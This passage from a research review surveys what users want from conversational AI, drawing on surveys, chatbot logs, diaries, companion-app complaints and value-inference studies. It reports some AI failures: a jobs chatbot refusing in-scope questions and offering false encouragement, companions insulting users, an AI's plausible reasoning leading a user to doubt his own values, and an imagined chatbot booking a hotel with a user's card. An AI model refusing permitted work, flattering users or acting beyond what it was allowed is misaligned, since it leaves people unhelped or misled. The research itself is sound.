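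The fairness results are also puzzling. Benk and colleagues single out equal output as the criterion with unusual agreement behind it. It beat four of its five rivals, but only its win over data curation (66%) exceeds the margin of error, and it lost to content moderation by 38% to 62%. Content moderation lost to all four of the other criteria. Taken at face value, a majority preferred content moderation to equal output, equal output to plurality of opinion, and plurality of opinion to content moderation. Groups can have circular preferences like this even when every member is consistent. Chance or a misprint could also explain the result. If the 38% and 62% were swapped, equal output would beat every rival, which would match Benk and colleagues' description.

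Another, more basic limit of the survey is that participants only compared criteria within the same standard, so the results can't show whether they care more about equal output than about data protection, for example. They also didn't face conflicts in which meeting one standard meant giving up part of another.

### The public and the people who build AI

An older survey, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, did ask about such conflicts. It appeared in 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and concerns four systems that make predictions: one detects disease for a clinic, one screens loan applicants for a bank, one matches advertisements to viewers, and one recommends movies. Jakesch and colleagues adapted Schwartz's questionnaire on general human values, replacing his values with 12 of their own (standards, in this report's terms), most of them from ethics guidelines.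 After removing inattentive respondents, they had answers from 516 people who matched the US population on characteristics such as age, race and income, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labeling data), and 140 AI practitioners.

When asked to choose the five most important of the 12 standards, 76% of the public sample chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most of the standards less important than the public did. Safety probably ranked first partly because its definition covered reliable performance as well as physical, emotional and psychological harm.

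When standards conflicted, majorities in every group put privacy ahead of performance and fairness, and safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across all groups combined, people favored performance for the medical system and the movie recommender, but fairness for the bank and the advertiser. A single ranking of standards would hide these differences between settings. For example, someone may accept a medical system that works better for some patients than for others if it finds more disease overall, but object to a similar trade-off in lending.

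Practitioners' answers differ from the public's partly because the two groups differ in politics and demographics. In the survey, 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most standards higher, and their smaller share among practitioners explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. People who had experienced discrimination were more likely than others to put fairness ahead of privacy, but no more likely to put it ahead of performance.

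These group differences are a poor guide to any one person's ratings. The setting, the sample and all the personal characteristics together explained only about 6% to 14% of the variation in importance ratings, so most of the disagreement was between people who were similar on these measures. The practitioners may not have been typical, because most of them responded to an open call on Twitter.

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave the same tasks to language models and compared the results with the human answers from 2022. The eight most consistent models all chose the same top five as the practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five had performance in place of fairness. Across all 12 standards, the models' rankings correlated between 0.69 and 0.88 with the practitioners' and only between 0.37 and 0.53 with the public's.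 The models date from around 2024, so newer ones may answer differently. Still, researchers who try to save money by having a language model answer in place of users could end up with developers' priorities instead.

A newer survey, limited to transparency, found more agreement between users and developers. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith, Chopra and colleagues questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 developers and 56 people who make or advise on policy for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, chiefly accuracy and privacy. This is compatible with the 2022 findings, since people can agree on the purpose of transparency and still disagree about how much fairness matters.

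The groups differed more in how well they thought their needs were met. Only 28% of users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Smith and colleagues also asked about 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, privacy policies and independent audits. They measured the gap between how important people found each feature and how many reported that their AI tool had it, and the gaps were substantially larger for users than for builders.

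That measure leaves out everyone who was unsure whether a feature existed. This probably matters little for something visible in the conversation, such as a source citation, but it could matter a lot for independent audits, because many users don't know whether anyone has audited their chatbot. A small gap could mean that most tools have the feature, or only that the few people who felt able to answer believed so.

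*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users about system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot and that take precedence over what users type. Users gave particular priority to privacy protection and freedom from bias. Privacy thus ranks at or near the top in surveys that differ in date, participants and type of AI.

### Answers without a list

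The agreement on privacy is less impressive if the surveys produced it by mentioning privacy. People rarely call something unimportant when a researcher presents it as an ethical standard. Even the lowest-rated standard, sustainability, averaged 61 out of 100 in the survey by Benk and colleagues.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale, shows what people write without a list to choose from. The 1,500 respondents, English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, imagined instructing an AI model and described in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, 21% wanted the AI to keep people from danger, and 12% mentioned equality or social justice. Only 2% asked for privacy, and 1% for protection of the environment.

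People may still care about privacy even if they didn't mention it. The question was about how an AI should behave, which invites answers about its manner and the quality of its replies. A company can sell conversations however well its chatbot behaves, so someone who worried about that might not have thought to mention it. The answers also averaged only about 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" preferences and point out that people may leave out things they take for granted. But the contrast does show that a high rating for privacy on a list is not evidence that people think of privacy unprompted.

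Truthfulness, by far the most common wish in the open answers, isn't one of the 13 standards. In the criteria that Benk and colleagues print in full, it appears only as "responsible output" under accountability. Someone who mainly wants a chatbot to tell the truth could express part of that wish by rating accountability or performance highly, but no one could tell from the ratings that this was the reason.

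Respondents who asked for truth applied different tests for it. Some wanted the AI to gather facts from all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to scientific procedures such as peer review. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. Respondents also commonly asked the AI to admit when it was unsure. These criteria can conflict. An answer that reports the expert consensus and leaves out fringe views would satisfy a user who trusts experts but not one who wants to hear every side.

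Respondents wanted opposite things on some criteria. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on what it may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often because they saw them as censorship. Two people who disagree about such limits could both rate safety as very important, and would then appear to agree in a ranking of standards by importance. Many respondents also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. Neither a rating nor a choice between two criteria can record these conditions.

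Benk and colleagues took some steps to avoid steering the answers toward their own standards, such as first asking interviewees for their own definitions. Interviewees also raised worries that don't fit neatly under a single heading. A psychology student feared that future generations would ask ChatGPT about every area of life and "never use our own heads". The social worker imagined asking a chatbot to search for a hotel and finding that it had booked one, because it had access to their credit card.

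The list almost certainly still influenced the criteria. Interviewees read a formal definition immediately before they named criteria, and a definition of accountability that mentions responsibility makes "clear responsibilities" an easy answer. The criteria are also spread fairly evenly across the standards, probably because the researchers asked for criteria under every one. If they had asked only what makes a chatbot acceptable, they might have heard a great deal about truth and data and almost nothing about robustness.

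However, open questions also bias answers toward what people already know about, which for these interviewees was mainly privacy and data. When asked what mattered most, the teacher said, "Before the discussion I would have said explainability and privacy", but now chose accountability. The interviewer may have suggested that answer, or the teacher may never before have had a reason to consider who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes.

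## What users run into in real conversations

People reacting to a particular answer in a conversation, rather than rating a list of standards, may object to something they would never have thought to put on a list. To find out what users object to in practice, researchers have read chatbot logs, asked users to keep diaries and collected complaints from social media.

### Forgetting, false encouragement and refusal

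In early 2024, a major European public employment service launched a chatbot to answer questions about jobs and training. It ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that much better ones have since replaced, and drew on databases of occupations and courses. Users soon complained in public about false information and job recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied the chatbot's logs from February and March 2024, which contain 16,908 sessions.

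Many sessions were useless for this purpose, such as those in which people asked how to make lasagna or told the chatbot to ignore its instructions to see what would happen. The researchers kept the 1,863 sessions that were in the main language and in which the user had sent more than one message, had not restarted the chat and had not clicked on a ready-made question. They then selected the 187 in which users had disclosed something that might make them vulnerable, such as an illness, a disability, money trouble, a pregnancy or migrant status. The chatbot gave 593 answers in these sessions.

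Five researchers read a random sample of conversations and made a first list of values and of ways the chatbot had failed to respect them. Three coders and the lead researcher then checked the 593 answers against the list, revising it as they went. The final list had nine values and 32 kinds of misalignment.

| Value | What it asks of the chatbot | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attentivity | Keep track of important information | Suggests teaching to a user who no longer wants to teach |
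| Helpfulness | Give answers that fit the request | Refuses to give information on basic computer training |
| Coherence | Use consistent language throughout | Says hello in the middle of the conversation |
| Constructiveness | Give useful, realistic advice | Leaves out how unlikely a user is to succeed as a YouTuber |
| Courtesy | Use respectful, appropriate language | Addresses an adolescent as "Dear Sir" |
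| Prudence | Judge which information matters | Suggests a career in dietetics because a user is overweight |
| Sensitivity | React appropriately to disclosures | Sends a user with a minor health limitation to a disability organization |
| Truthfulness | Get the facts right | Gives a wrong address and phone number |
| Clarity | Use language that is easy to follow | Uses abbreviations without explaining them |

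Motnikar and colleagues call all nine "values", but most work more like standards, and each of the 32 kinds of misalignment is a failure to meet a criterion. Under attentivity, for example, the criteria are whether the chatbot remembers what the user has said, avoids repeating its own answers, and keeps track of where it is in the conversation.

The chatbot failed on attentivity most often, in 25.8% of the answers, and on clarity least often, in 6.1%. The main problem with attentivity was that the chatbot repeated all or part of an earlier answer. It also sometimes treated a user's reply as a new question. Lapses like these are worse after a user has shared personal information. If the woman with the palpitations had listed her medicines and the chatbot had then asked whether she took any, she might reasonably have wondered why she had told it.

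The 25.8% figure does not apply to ordinary use. The researchers had removed sessions with only one message, in which a chatbot has nothing to forget. They also counted some failures again at each later answer. Newer models probably also forget less.

The most common failure of constructiveness was *overoptimism*, or misplaced encouragement, such as "It's never too late!" A typical question in the logs was whether a person could become a doctor at 40. An answer that opened with that phrase and left out the years of training would be friendly and not strictly false, but it wouldn't help the user decide. For an unemployed person choosing what to retrain for, misplaced encouragement could do more harm than rudeness.

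The most common failure of helpfulness was refusing to answer questions within the chatbot's subject, such as the one about computer training. A rule meant to keep the chatbot on its subject may have been too broad, though the transcripts aren't enough to confirm this. Users of general-purpose chatbots complain about refusals too. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey, the top two of 170 written frustrations were invented facts and censorship. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes these as a direct tradeoff for engineers, presumably because making a chatbot more willing to answer also makes it more likely to guess.

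### Who decides that an answer failed

The jobseekers did not judge these answers. The coders inferred the harm from the transcripts and may have been wrong about some of it. "Dear Sir" might have amused the adolescent, and a discouraged jobseeker might have been glad to read that it is never too late.

The coders also revised their own judgments. They noted 1,034 problems while working individually, but only 585 remained after they had discussed the cases, merged some categories and dropped whatever they agreed was not a problem. Each coder read different sessions, so there is no measure of how often two of them would have flagged the same answer. Motnikar and colleagues reject such measures as too crude for value judgments and rely instead on discussion, which can settle differences within a team but can't reveal a blind spot that the whole team shares.

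The team's categories can also hide what users complained about. Public criticism of the chatbot had centered on bias, especially gender bias, but fairness is not among the team's nine values. Motnikar and colleagues instead split bias into several problems. When the chatbot assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, for instance, they classed it as a failure of prudence. They argue that avoiding gender bias also requires fitting answers, the right form of address and consistency throughout the conversation. This breakdown is useful to developers, who can't repair "bias" in general.

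But researchers can catch errors that users can't. The chatbot quoted one salary range that applied only to workers covered by a collective agreement, and a user who believed the figure would have had no complaint.

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) relied on users' own judgments instead. In their study, *MonitrLLM*, 26 college students spent two weeks submitting ChatGPT conversations that they thought worth reflecting on, with notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers analyzed 194 of these conversations and counted one as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that it had not met the student's goal. By that test, 23.1% failed, although average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. The most common problem was that ChatGPT misinterpreted the request. This suggests that failures to understand what users say matter to users as well as to coders.

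Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. Long conversations may give a chatbot more chances to go wrong, or people may keep typing because the first answer was poor. Either way, the employment study kept only sessions with more than one message, so its conversations probably went worse than usual.

### What twelve researchers recorded

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) also let users decide what counted as misalignment. This could be any moment when a response did not fit what made sense, felt right or seemed important in the situation. The 12 participants were researchers in fields from machine learning to the humanities, with varying experience of using language models in their work. They kept "misalignment diaries" and then discussed the entries in four small workshops.

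Many entries describe plain failures at a task. Participants found authors who did not exist, incorrect quotations and made-up links. ChatGPT gave one participant code fixes that it called bulletproof, but they didn't work. Another participant spent longer prompting for a figure than it would have taken to draw it by hand. A few participants were satisfied with what they got.

Other entries describe problems that only someone who knew the field would have noticed. One participant asked in general terms for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another was planning research with vulnerable people and asked what to do if those people became distressed. The model suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis did not fit the "lived experience" approach. A reader who didn't work with vulnerable people might have taken that for sound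 methodological advice.

In the workshops, participants described what had happened and then identified which values were at risk. The researchers gave them a definition of values but no list to choose from. Participants repeatedly mentioned scientific integrity and reliability, and also brought up nuance, replicability and intellectual humility. Some values, such as sustainability, care for people and respect, came from outside their work. Participants often wanted the model to behave well so that they could behave well themselves. For example, a scholar might want a model to be transparent about its sources so that the scholar can be honest with readers. One group saw a conflict between reliability and sustainability, which could arise if checking an answer takes many more prompts and therefore more energy.

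These values are less direct evidence than the diary entries. Arzberger and colleagues report that values rarely came up explicitly and that participants often struggled to connect an incident with a value. Someone who finds an invented citation knows at once that something is wrong, but may decide only later, in a group of colleagues, that the problem involved integrity.

Participants also differed in how they responded to misalignment. Those with more technical experience were more willing to reword their prompts, add examples or start a new chat. Others did not want to, including one who knew no prompting tricks and "wasn't really interested to learn". Some saw avoiding the model as a matter of principle. A group whose members worked with vulnerable people thought it was legitimate to withdraw when the model's behavior conflicted with care for those people. Another group was worried about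 the environmental impact, and one of its members proposed a daily limit on use.

It can be hard to infer users' criteria from their behavior, because a user who gives up and closes the window may leave the same record as one who got what they wanted. Arzberger and colleagues warn that tools for correcting a model can shift work onto users who don't have the time or desire to do it, so they think such tools should be optional.

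### When an AI companion insults its user

Few people can dismiss a bad answer from a chatbot they regard as a partner or friend. AI companions, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, are chatbots that play a character, often over months of conversation. For *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), Fan, Pei and colleagues collected 77 social media posts complaining about discriminatory statements by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such statements.

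The complaints fall into six groups: misogyny (48 posts), bias against LGBTQ+ people (30 posts), and complaints concerning appearance, disability, race and social class. At least one post counts under both misogyny and anti-LGBTQ+ bias. One companion told a user that it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman". Another threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window during a role-played argument. The researchers searched for posts with words such as "misogyny" and "racism", so the collection illustrates these complaints but doesn't show how common they are.

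The insults hurt users even though they knew they were talking to a program. One interviewee turned to a companion for comfort after being bullied and was mocked again. The interviewee said it felt as if "a friend had betrayed you". The remark was offensive in itself, and as a reply to someone who had just been bullied, it also lacked the tact that the employment chatbot's coders had looked for.

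Fan and colleagues found three ways in which users explained the statements, and many interviewees used more than one:

| How users saw the companion | Why it discriminated | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|
| A machine (17 of 20 interviewees) | Biased training data or careless design | Rewind the chat, regenerate or rewrite the answer; give it a low rating |
| A baby (all 20) | Other users had taught it bad habits | Reason with it; persuade it gently; get angry |
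| A cosplayer, or costumed role-player (11) | It was playing a prejudiced character | Change the character's description; step outside the story to object |

Fan and colleagues point out that users' explanations are only loosely linked to their responses. But an explanation could change whether a user found a remark acceptable. One user who had chosen to talk to a "playboy" character generally didn't mind some prejudice from it and even found this fitting. Another was unsure whether to teach gender equality to a character from ancient China. Users could therefore judge the same sentence to be good acting or sexism, depending on whether they blamed the role or the system. These explanations work like the naïve theories that shaped people's trust in the virtual doctor.

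Nothing users tried worked reliably. Rewinding the chat removed the remark, but another often followed, and rewinding also erased shared memories. One woman compared it to making a boyfriend forget several months because of something he had said in anger. When users stepped outside the story, the companion usually apologized quickly, but its character didn't change. Users trusted patient reasoning and gentle persuasion more, and thought their effects lasted longer. Anger sometimes worked, but two interviewees argued with their companions for hours without success and ended up distressed.

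The researchers did not measure whether users succeeded, so these accounts reflect only what users believed. One interviewee's experience suggests a limit to persuasion. Their companion had become gentler over many conversations, but the same character still made discriminatory remarks when the interviewee approached it from a new account. The persuasion may have changed only the conversation history the model worked from, and not the model, in which case other users may still get such remarks.

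### Stated criteria and failures in use

The people Benk and colleagues surveyed rated privacy, safety and security highest, and wanted to know what happens to their data. But the failures that coders, diarists and companion users noticed were mostly chatbots losing track of what people said, treating them tactlessly or not doing their job. People may think more about data and governance when asked abstract questions, and more about attention, tact and competence when they use a chatbot.

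Some stated criteria do match failures in use. The interviewees' wish for truthful output covers the invented citations, and their wish for balanced viewpoints covers the American slant on slavery. Unbiased output, which they listed under safety, covers the companions' insults. However, none of the criteria that Benk and colleagues print in full asks whether a chatbot remembers what the user said, responds tactfully to a disclosure or avoids false encouragement. (Some of these could be among the eight criteria for user experience, which appear only in the extended version of the paper.)

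The comparison is partly biased, though, because coders reading transcripts can find faults in a chatbot's answers but can't see whether a company sold the conversation. The 187 sessions from the employment service were full of health problems and money worries, and researchers could read them because the service had kept them. Some users might have minded the service keeping their sessions more than any clumsy phrase, but the coding couldn't detect that.

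A fairer test needs a source in which both kinds of complaint could appear, such as the Reddit discussions that Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected for *Towards Trustworthy AI*. They gathered 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used a language model to sort the problems users reported into seven categories from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

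| Category | Share of reported problems |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% |
| Safe | 6.4% |
| Fair | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 3.9% |
| Explainable | 1.2% |

More than half of the problems concern competence, such as false statements, inconsistent performance or misread requests, and privacy ranks near the bottom. The exact order of the small categories is uncertain because the language model's categorization matched the researchers' in 87% of a test sample. Errors at that rate could easily distort a category with a 4% share, but they could hardly explain the gap between 4% and 58%. Accountability's second place is weaker evidence of an interest in governance than it seems, because the category includes complaints such as a hard-to-find app icon.

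Li and colleagues suggest that people report what they notice immediately in daily use. The privacy complaints they quote fit this explanation. One Gemini user objected that turning off training on their conversations also meant losing their chat history, and another complained that Gemini would not forget information when asked. In both cases, a normally hidden practice showed up in the interface, so data handling can bother people during use when they can see it.

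Attention and tact are harder to find in the Reddit data because the framework has no category for them. Other evidence suggests that, in some settings, users care about an AI's manner at least as much as its competence. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) classifies 621 cases of dissatisfaction after live conversations with AI models. In 57% of them, users mentioned at least one of three problems with conversation quality, such as answers that were too long or an exchange that didn't flow. These complaints far outnumbered those about technical ability.

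The evidence is weaker for the other half of the hypothesis, that abstract questions bring out concerns about data and governance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* also asked an abstract question, and respondents mentioned truthfulness far more often than privacy. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) reports what people at a research software conference wrote when asked what they disliked about working with language models. They wrote 15 notes about missing capabilities, 13 about reliability, and 13 about data privacy and environmental or social concerns. A general question can evidently bring out concerns about competence, data or both.

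People seem to judge a conversational AI by whichever criteria the question or situation brings to mind. Benk and colleagues briefed their survey participants on the risks of language models before showing them the standards, and the briefing may have made them think of data. Someone who gets a reply that ignores their last message will think about how attentive the AI is.

The concern for privacy can still be sincere. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive data. The paper started from the premise that many people share sensitive details with chatbots anyway. They may do so because they need help and see no alternative. The musician whom Benk and colleagues interviewed felt "at the mercy of others" and obliged to trust them. A user who feels that way may stop mentioning privacy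 but still care about it.

### Different people and different tasks

The studies may instead have found different criteria because they looked at different people doing different things. A jobseeker who has just disclosed a disability has a special reason to care about tact, as a scholar does about invented citations and someone in love with a chatbot does about insults. By contrast, the people who answered the survey by Benk and colleagues had no particular task.

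The studies can't rule this out, since none of them asked the same people for both their criteria in the abstract and their complaints from actual use. The Reddit data count somewhat against it, because they cover many kinds of task and competence still ranks far ahead of privacy. But Reddit users are not typical either, and Li and colleagues note that older people and non-English speakers may be underrepresented. The students' reports are less useful than they seem, because Ojewale and colleagues told participants not to submit sensitive or private conversations, where privacy and tact would matter most.

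The rival explanation fits sustainability better. Sustainability came last in the ratings Benk and colleagues collected, yet it was central to one of the workshops on misalignment diaries. Users can't see how much energy a model uses during a conversation, so use alone is unlikely to have brought the issue to mind. The workshop had three participants, two from human–computer interaction and one from the humanities, and a different three might not have raised it.

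## Judging whether an AI has understood one's own values

Some users also judge a chatbot by whether it understands what matters to them, especially when they ask it for personal advice or let it write in their name. A chatbot can remember everything a user has told it and still not understand this. The user seems to be the best judge of whether it does, since no auditor knows her values better than she does. But she may be wrong about herself, and an AI that describes her values may change how she sees them.

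In *AI and My Values*, Bhada Yun, Renn Su and April Yi Wang asked 20 people to judge an AI's attempts to understand them. Their method, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, requires a record of a person's interactions with an AI, a separate account of their values, and material for them to react to. The material shows how well the AI can *extract* values from the record, *embody* them by answering as the person would, and *explain* its conclusions.

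Participants first spent about a month chatting with "Day", a chatbot instructed to act as a friend and never call itself an AI, and sent an average of 159 messages. Day's basic instructions did not mention values, because the researchers wanted values to come up naturally. However, the chats were not quite ordinary small talk, because a second model wrote Day a new strategy before each session, and one version of its instructions included a question about the user's "core motivations, fears, values".

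Participants also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values. They rated each item from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A two-hour interview followed.

### The graph, the replies and the chart

In the first stage of the interview, participants explored a graph of the topics they had discussed with Day, arranged under headings such as work, people and culture. Colors showed whether they had spoken of a topic positively or negatively, and clicking a topic brought up the relevant messages and the AI's reasoning. Eighteen of the 20 agreed the graph was accurate. This was a fairly easy test to pass, since the topics came from their own messages. An engineering student pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her would be all about her job.

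The second stage tested whether the AI could speak for the participants. They answered two set questions, one about wealth and one about whether community or individual freedom matters more. They also wrote three questions they would use to vet a new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" For each question, they saw four unlabeled AI replies and rated how much each sounded like them, again from 1 to 6.

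| What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The paper converts these ratings to a percentage scale, where 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%, and reports an average of 77% alignment for the replies written from chats. This does not mean that 77% of the replies were right. The random replies averaged 51% on the same scale, and the replies written from 19 questionnaire scores averaged 73%, so a month of conversation added little beyond the questionnaire.

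In the third stage, the AI answered all 57 questionnaire items as if it were the participant, and the researchers plotted its answers on a chart. Participants compared charts without knowing their source. In one comparison, they saw the AI's chart beside the one from their own answers. Afterwards, they learned which was which and read the AI's reasoning for each item.

### How closely the ratings agreed

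Averaged over the 19 values, the AI's rating matched the participant's exactly on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would be within one point of each other 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs).

The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa for each value, which penalizes large misses more than small ones. It was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41) and averaged about 0.25. For independence of thought, the AI's rating was within a point of the participant's 74.6% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.01. Probably almost everyone rated this value highly, so the AI could come close by predicting a high rating for everyone, without knowing anything about the individual.

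The same caution applies to the moderate correlation of about 0.58 between the AI's scores and participants' own scores for the 19 values. Most people rate caring for those close to them above having power over others. An AI that assigned everyone the same typical profile would therefore also produce a positive correlation. (The agreement percentages all fit 63 answers per value, or 21 people with three items each, so they seem to include someone outside the reported 20.)

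Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire. Participants' answers to the three items on independence of thought were barely consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.18). The AI's answers were about as consistent as people's overall, but consistent answers could still be inaccurate. On "face", or concern for one's public image, the AI and the participants were equally consistent (alpha was 0.78 for both), but the AI's answers mostly didn't match the participants' own (kappa was 0.07).

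The AI also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. The researchers suspect that the model's training data made it lean toward openness to change. The low estimates of tradition may have another explanation. Only 6.3% of the topics in the chats fell under culture, and the AI had to choose a number even for values that never came up. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a model to infer people's values from their messages to friends, relatives and colleagues. In pilot tests, the model gave artificially low ratings to values that people had not discussed, so Koo and colleagues added a "no data" option. A lack of discussion can't explain the high estimates of self-direction, though, so the training data may also have contributed.

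Participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may underrepresent people with traditional or security-minded values, so the study is a poor guide to how well the AI would understand someone whose life centers on a religious community. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer or different mistakes.

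### Strength, links and reasons

Participants cared whether the AI had judged how strongly they held a value, as well as whether it had found the right values. One participant, who works in machine learning, gave a 2 to having the power to make people do what he wants. The AI gave it a 5 because he had enjoyed "psychoanalyzing" Day and provoking reactions from it. He had done those things, and the explanation sounded like him, but teasing a chatbot is weak evidence of a strong desire for control. A history graduate was pleased that the AI had rated his concern for national security at 5, as he had, and noticed that it had not given it a 6.

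Even if an AI correctly identifies what a person values, misjudging how strongly they value it can affect its advice. If it overestimated how much the woman with the palpitations cared about her privacy, for example, it might never suggest that she talk to her husband.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. Users rated 77.2% of these as accurate, but one made a similar complaint, "I only asked you one time," about an inference that treated a single request as a habit.

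A second criterion was whether the AI connected the right pieces of information about a person. The history graduate had never discussed national security with Day, so the AI inferred his view from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. The graduate thought the conclusion was fair. But when a PhD student said that being wealthy was important to him (5), the AI disagreed (2), citing a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. The student found the link "super forced".

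The AI also missed connections that were obvious to the user. A café cashier rated caring for nature at 6, but the AI rated it at 2, even though he had talked about meditation, which to him obviously overlaps with nature. Another person who meditates might not see that overlap. To meet this criterion, an AI has to know which things a particular user connects, and nobody can check that without asking the user.

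Participants also examined whether the AI's justification held. A business analyst had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. From this the AI concluded that it was very important to her that no one should ever shame her, and rated that item 6. She rated it 3, explaining that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The AI had quoted her correctly but confused private embarrassment with concern for public image. An AI can also arrive at the right number for a bad reason, and a user who sees only the chart would not notice.

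In its later summary of the study, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) lists strength, style and justification, with style in place of links. Style attracted the most comments in the second stage. An Italian speaker, for instance, complained about slang she would never use. But style is weak evidence that an AI understands someone's values, because it can copy their tone while getting their opinion wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings of the replies combine tone and opinion.

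Style matters more when an AI writes as the user. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI tools that rephrase people's negative thoughts, found that users related more to a rewrite the more they recognized themselves in it. Part of this recognition was whether the new perspective fitted their values and felt attainable.

An AI can also correctly infer something that a user thinks it shouldn't know. Monteiro and colleagues found that users rated 166 inferences as accurate but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of them. Users were also more comfortable with the AI platform using the inferences to improve conversations (an average of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5) than with advertisers using them (2.58). Similarly, 70% of participants in *AI and My Values* said that seeing an AI analyze their conversations did not make them uneasy, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology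 to build value profiles.

### Insight or persuasion?

After the interview, 13 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, but only seven agreed that AI systems can have them. Some of the 13 may have already agreed before the study, although the paper describes them as having left it "convinced". Participants' answers changed most on a different statement, that chatbots are helpful for understanding one's own thoughts and feelings. Participants could also agree that AI can understand human values without believing that the AI in the study had understood their own.

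Five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart to the one based on their own answers. They chose before learning which chart was which or reading the AI's reasoning for each item, so that reasoning can't have swayed them. But some may have been guessing. If ten participants had recognized and chosen their own chart and the other ten had chosen at random, about five would have picked the AI's.

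Both numbers are also imprecise. Even if the participants had been chosen at random, 13 out of 20 would be compatible with about 43% to 82% of the wider population, and five out of 20 with about 11% to 47%.

These results may mean that the AI showed people something true. A marketer who preferred the AI's chart realized that she had misread some of the questions. A consultant said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she might answer more like the AI if she took the questionnaire again. The cashier thought the AI had done best on the items he had found hardest to answer in the abstract. These are good reasons to doubt a questionnaire, and a researcher can check whether a question was misread. However, participants gave these reasons after learning that they had chosen the AI's chart, so they may have been trying to explain their choice.

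Alternatively, the AI may have talked people into its view. A PhD student in educational technology had rated his country's security and stability at 5. The AI gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read this he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The AI had wrongly assumed that he didn't care about the subject because he hadn't mentioned it, and a plausible sentence was enough to make him doubt his own answer. The researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine. The same man thought the AI had detected a wish to be rich that he had been hiding from himself. We can't tell from the interview whether that was a real insight or another case of deference.

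People tend to accept descriptions of themselves too easily, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) found that participants were generally convinced by made-up predictions about their behavior, whether the predictions supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) warns that the Barnum effect could lead users to trust what an AI tells them about themselves too much.

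The effect may explain why the replies written from random values still scored in the middle of the scale, since some participants said those replies were general enough to suit anyone. It can't explain why participants rated the replies written from their chats more than a point higher when the replies were unlabeled. The AI had evidently picked up something specific to each person, even if some of it was only style.

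Koo and colleagues questioned their 18 participants before showing them any results, so that the results could not persuade them. The questions included whether they showed more of a given value toward one friend than toward another. When participants chose one over the other, their choice matched the system's inference 71.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So an AI can detect differences that people already perceive in themselves. But the questions covered only the largest differences the system had found, and they concerned how people come across in a relationship, which is not necessarily what they value most.

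Participants reacted differently once they saw the evidence. One had answered the opposite of what the system inferred, but conceded after reading the conversations, "I can't dispute any of the logic." Another rejected a low rating because the AI had taken a joke with his mother literally. Showing people the messages behind an inference can therefore help them reject a bad one as well as accept a good one.

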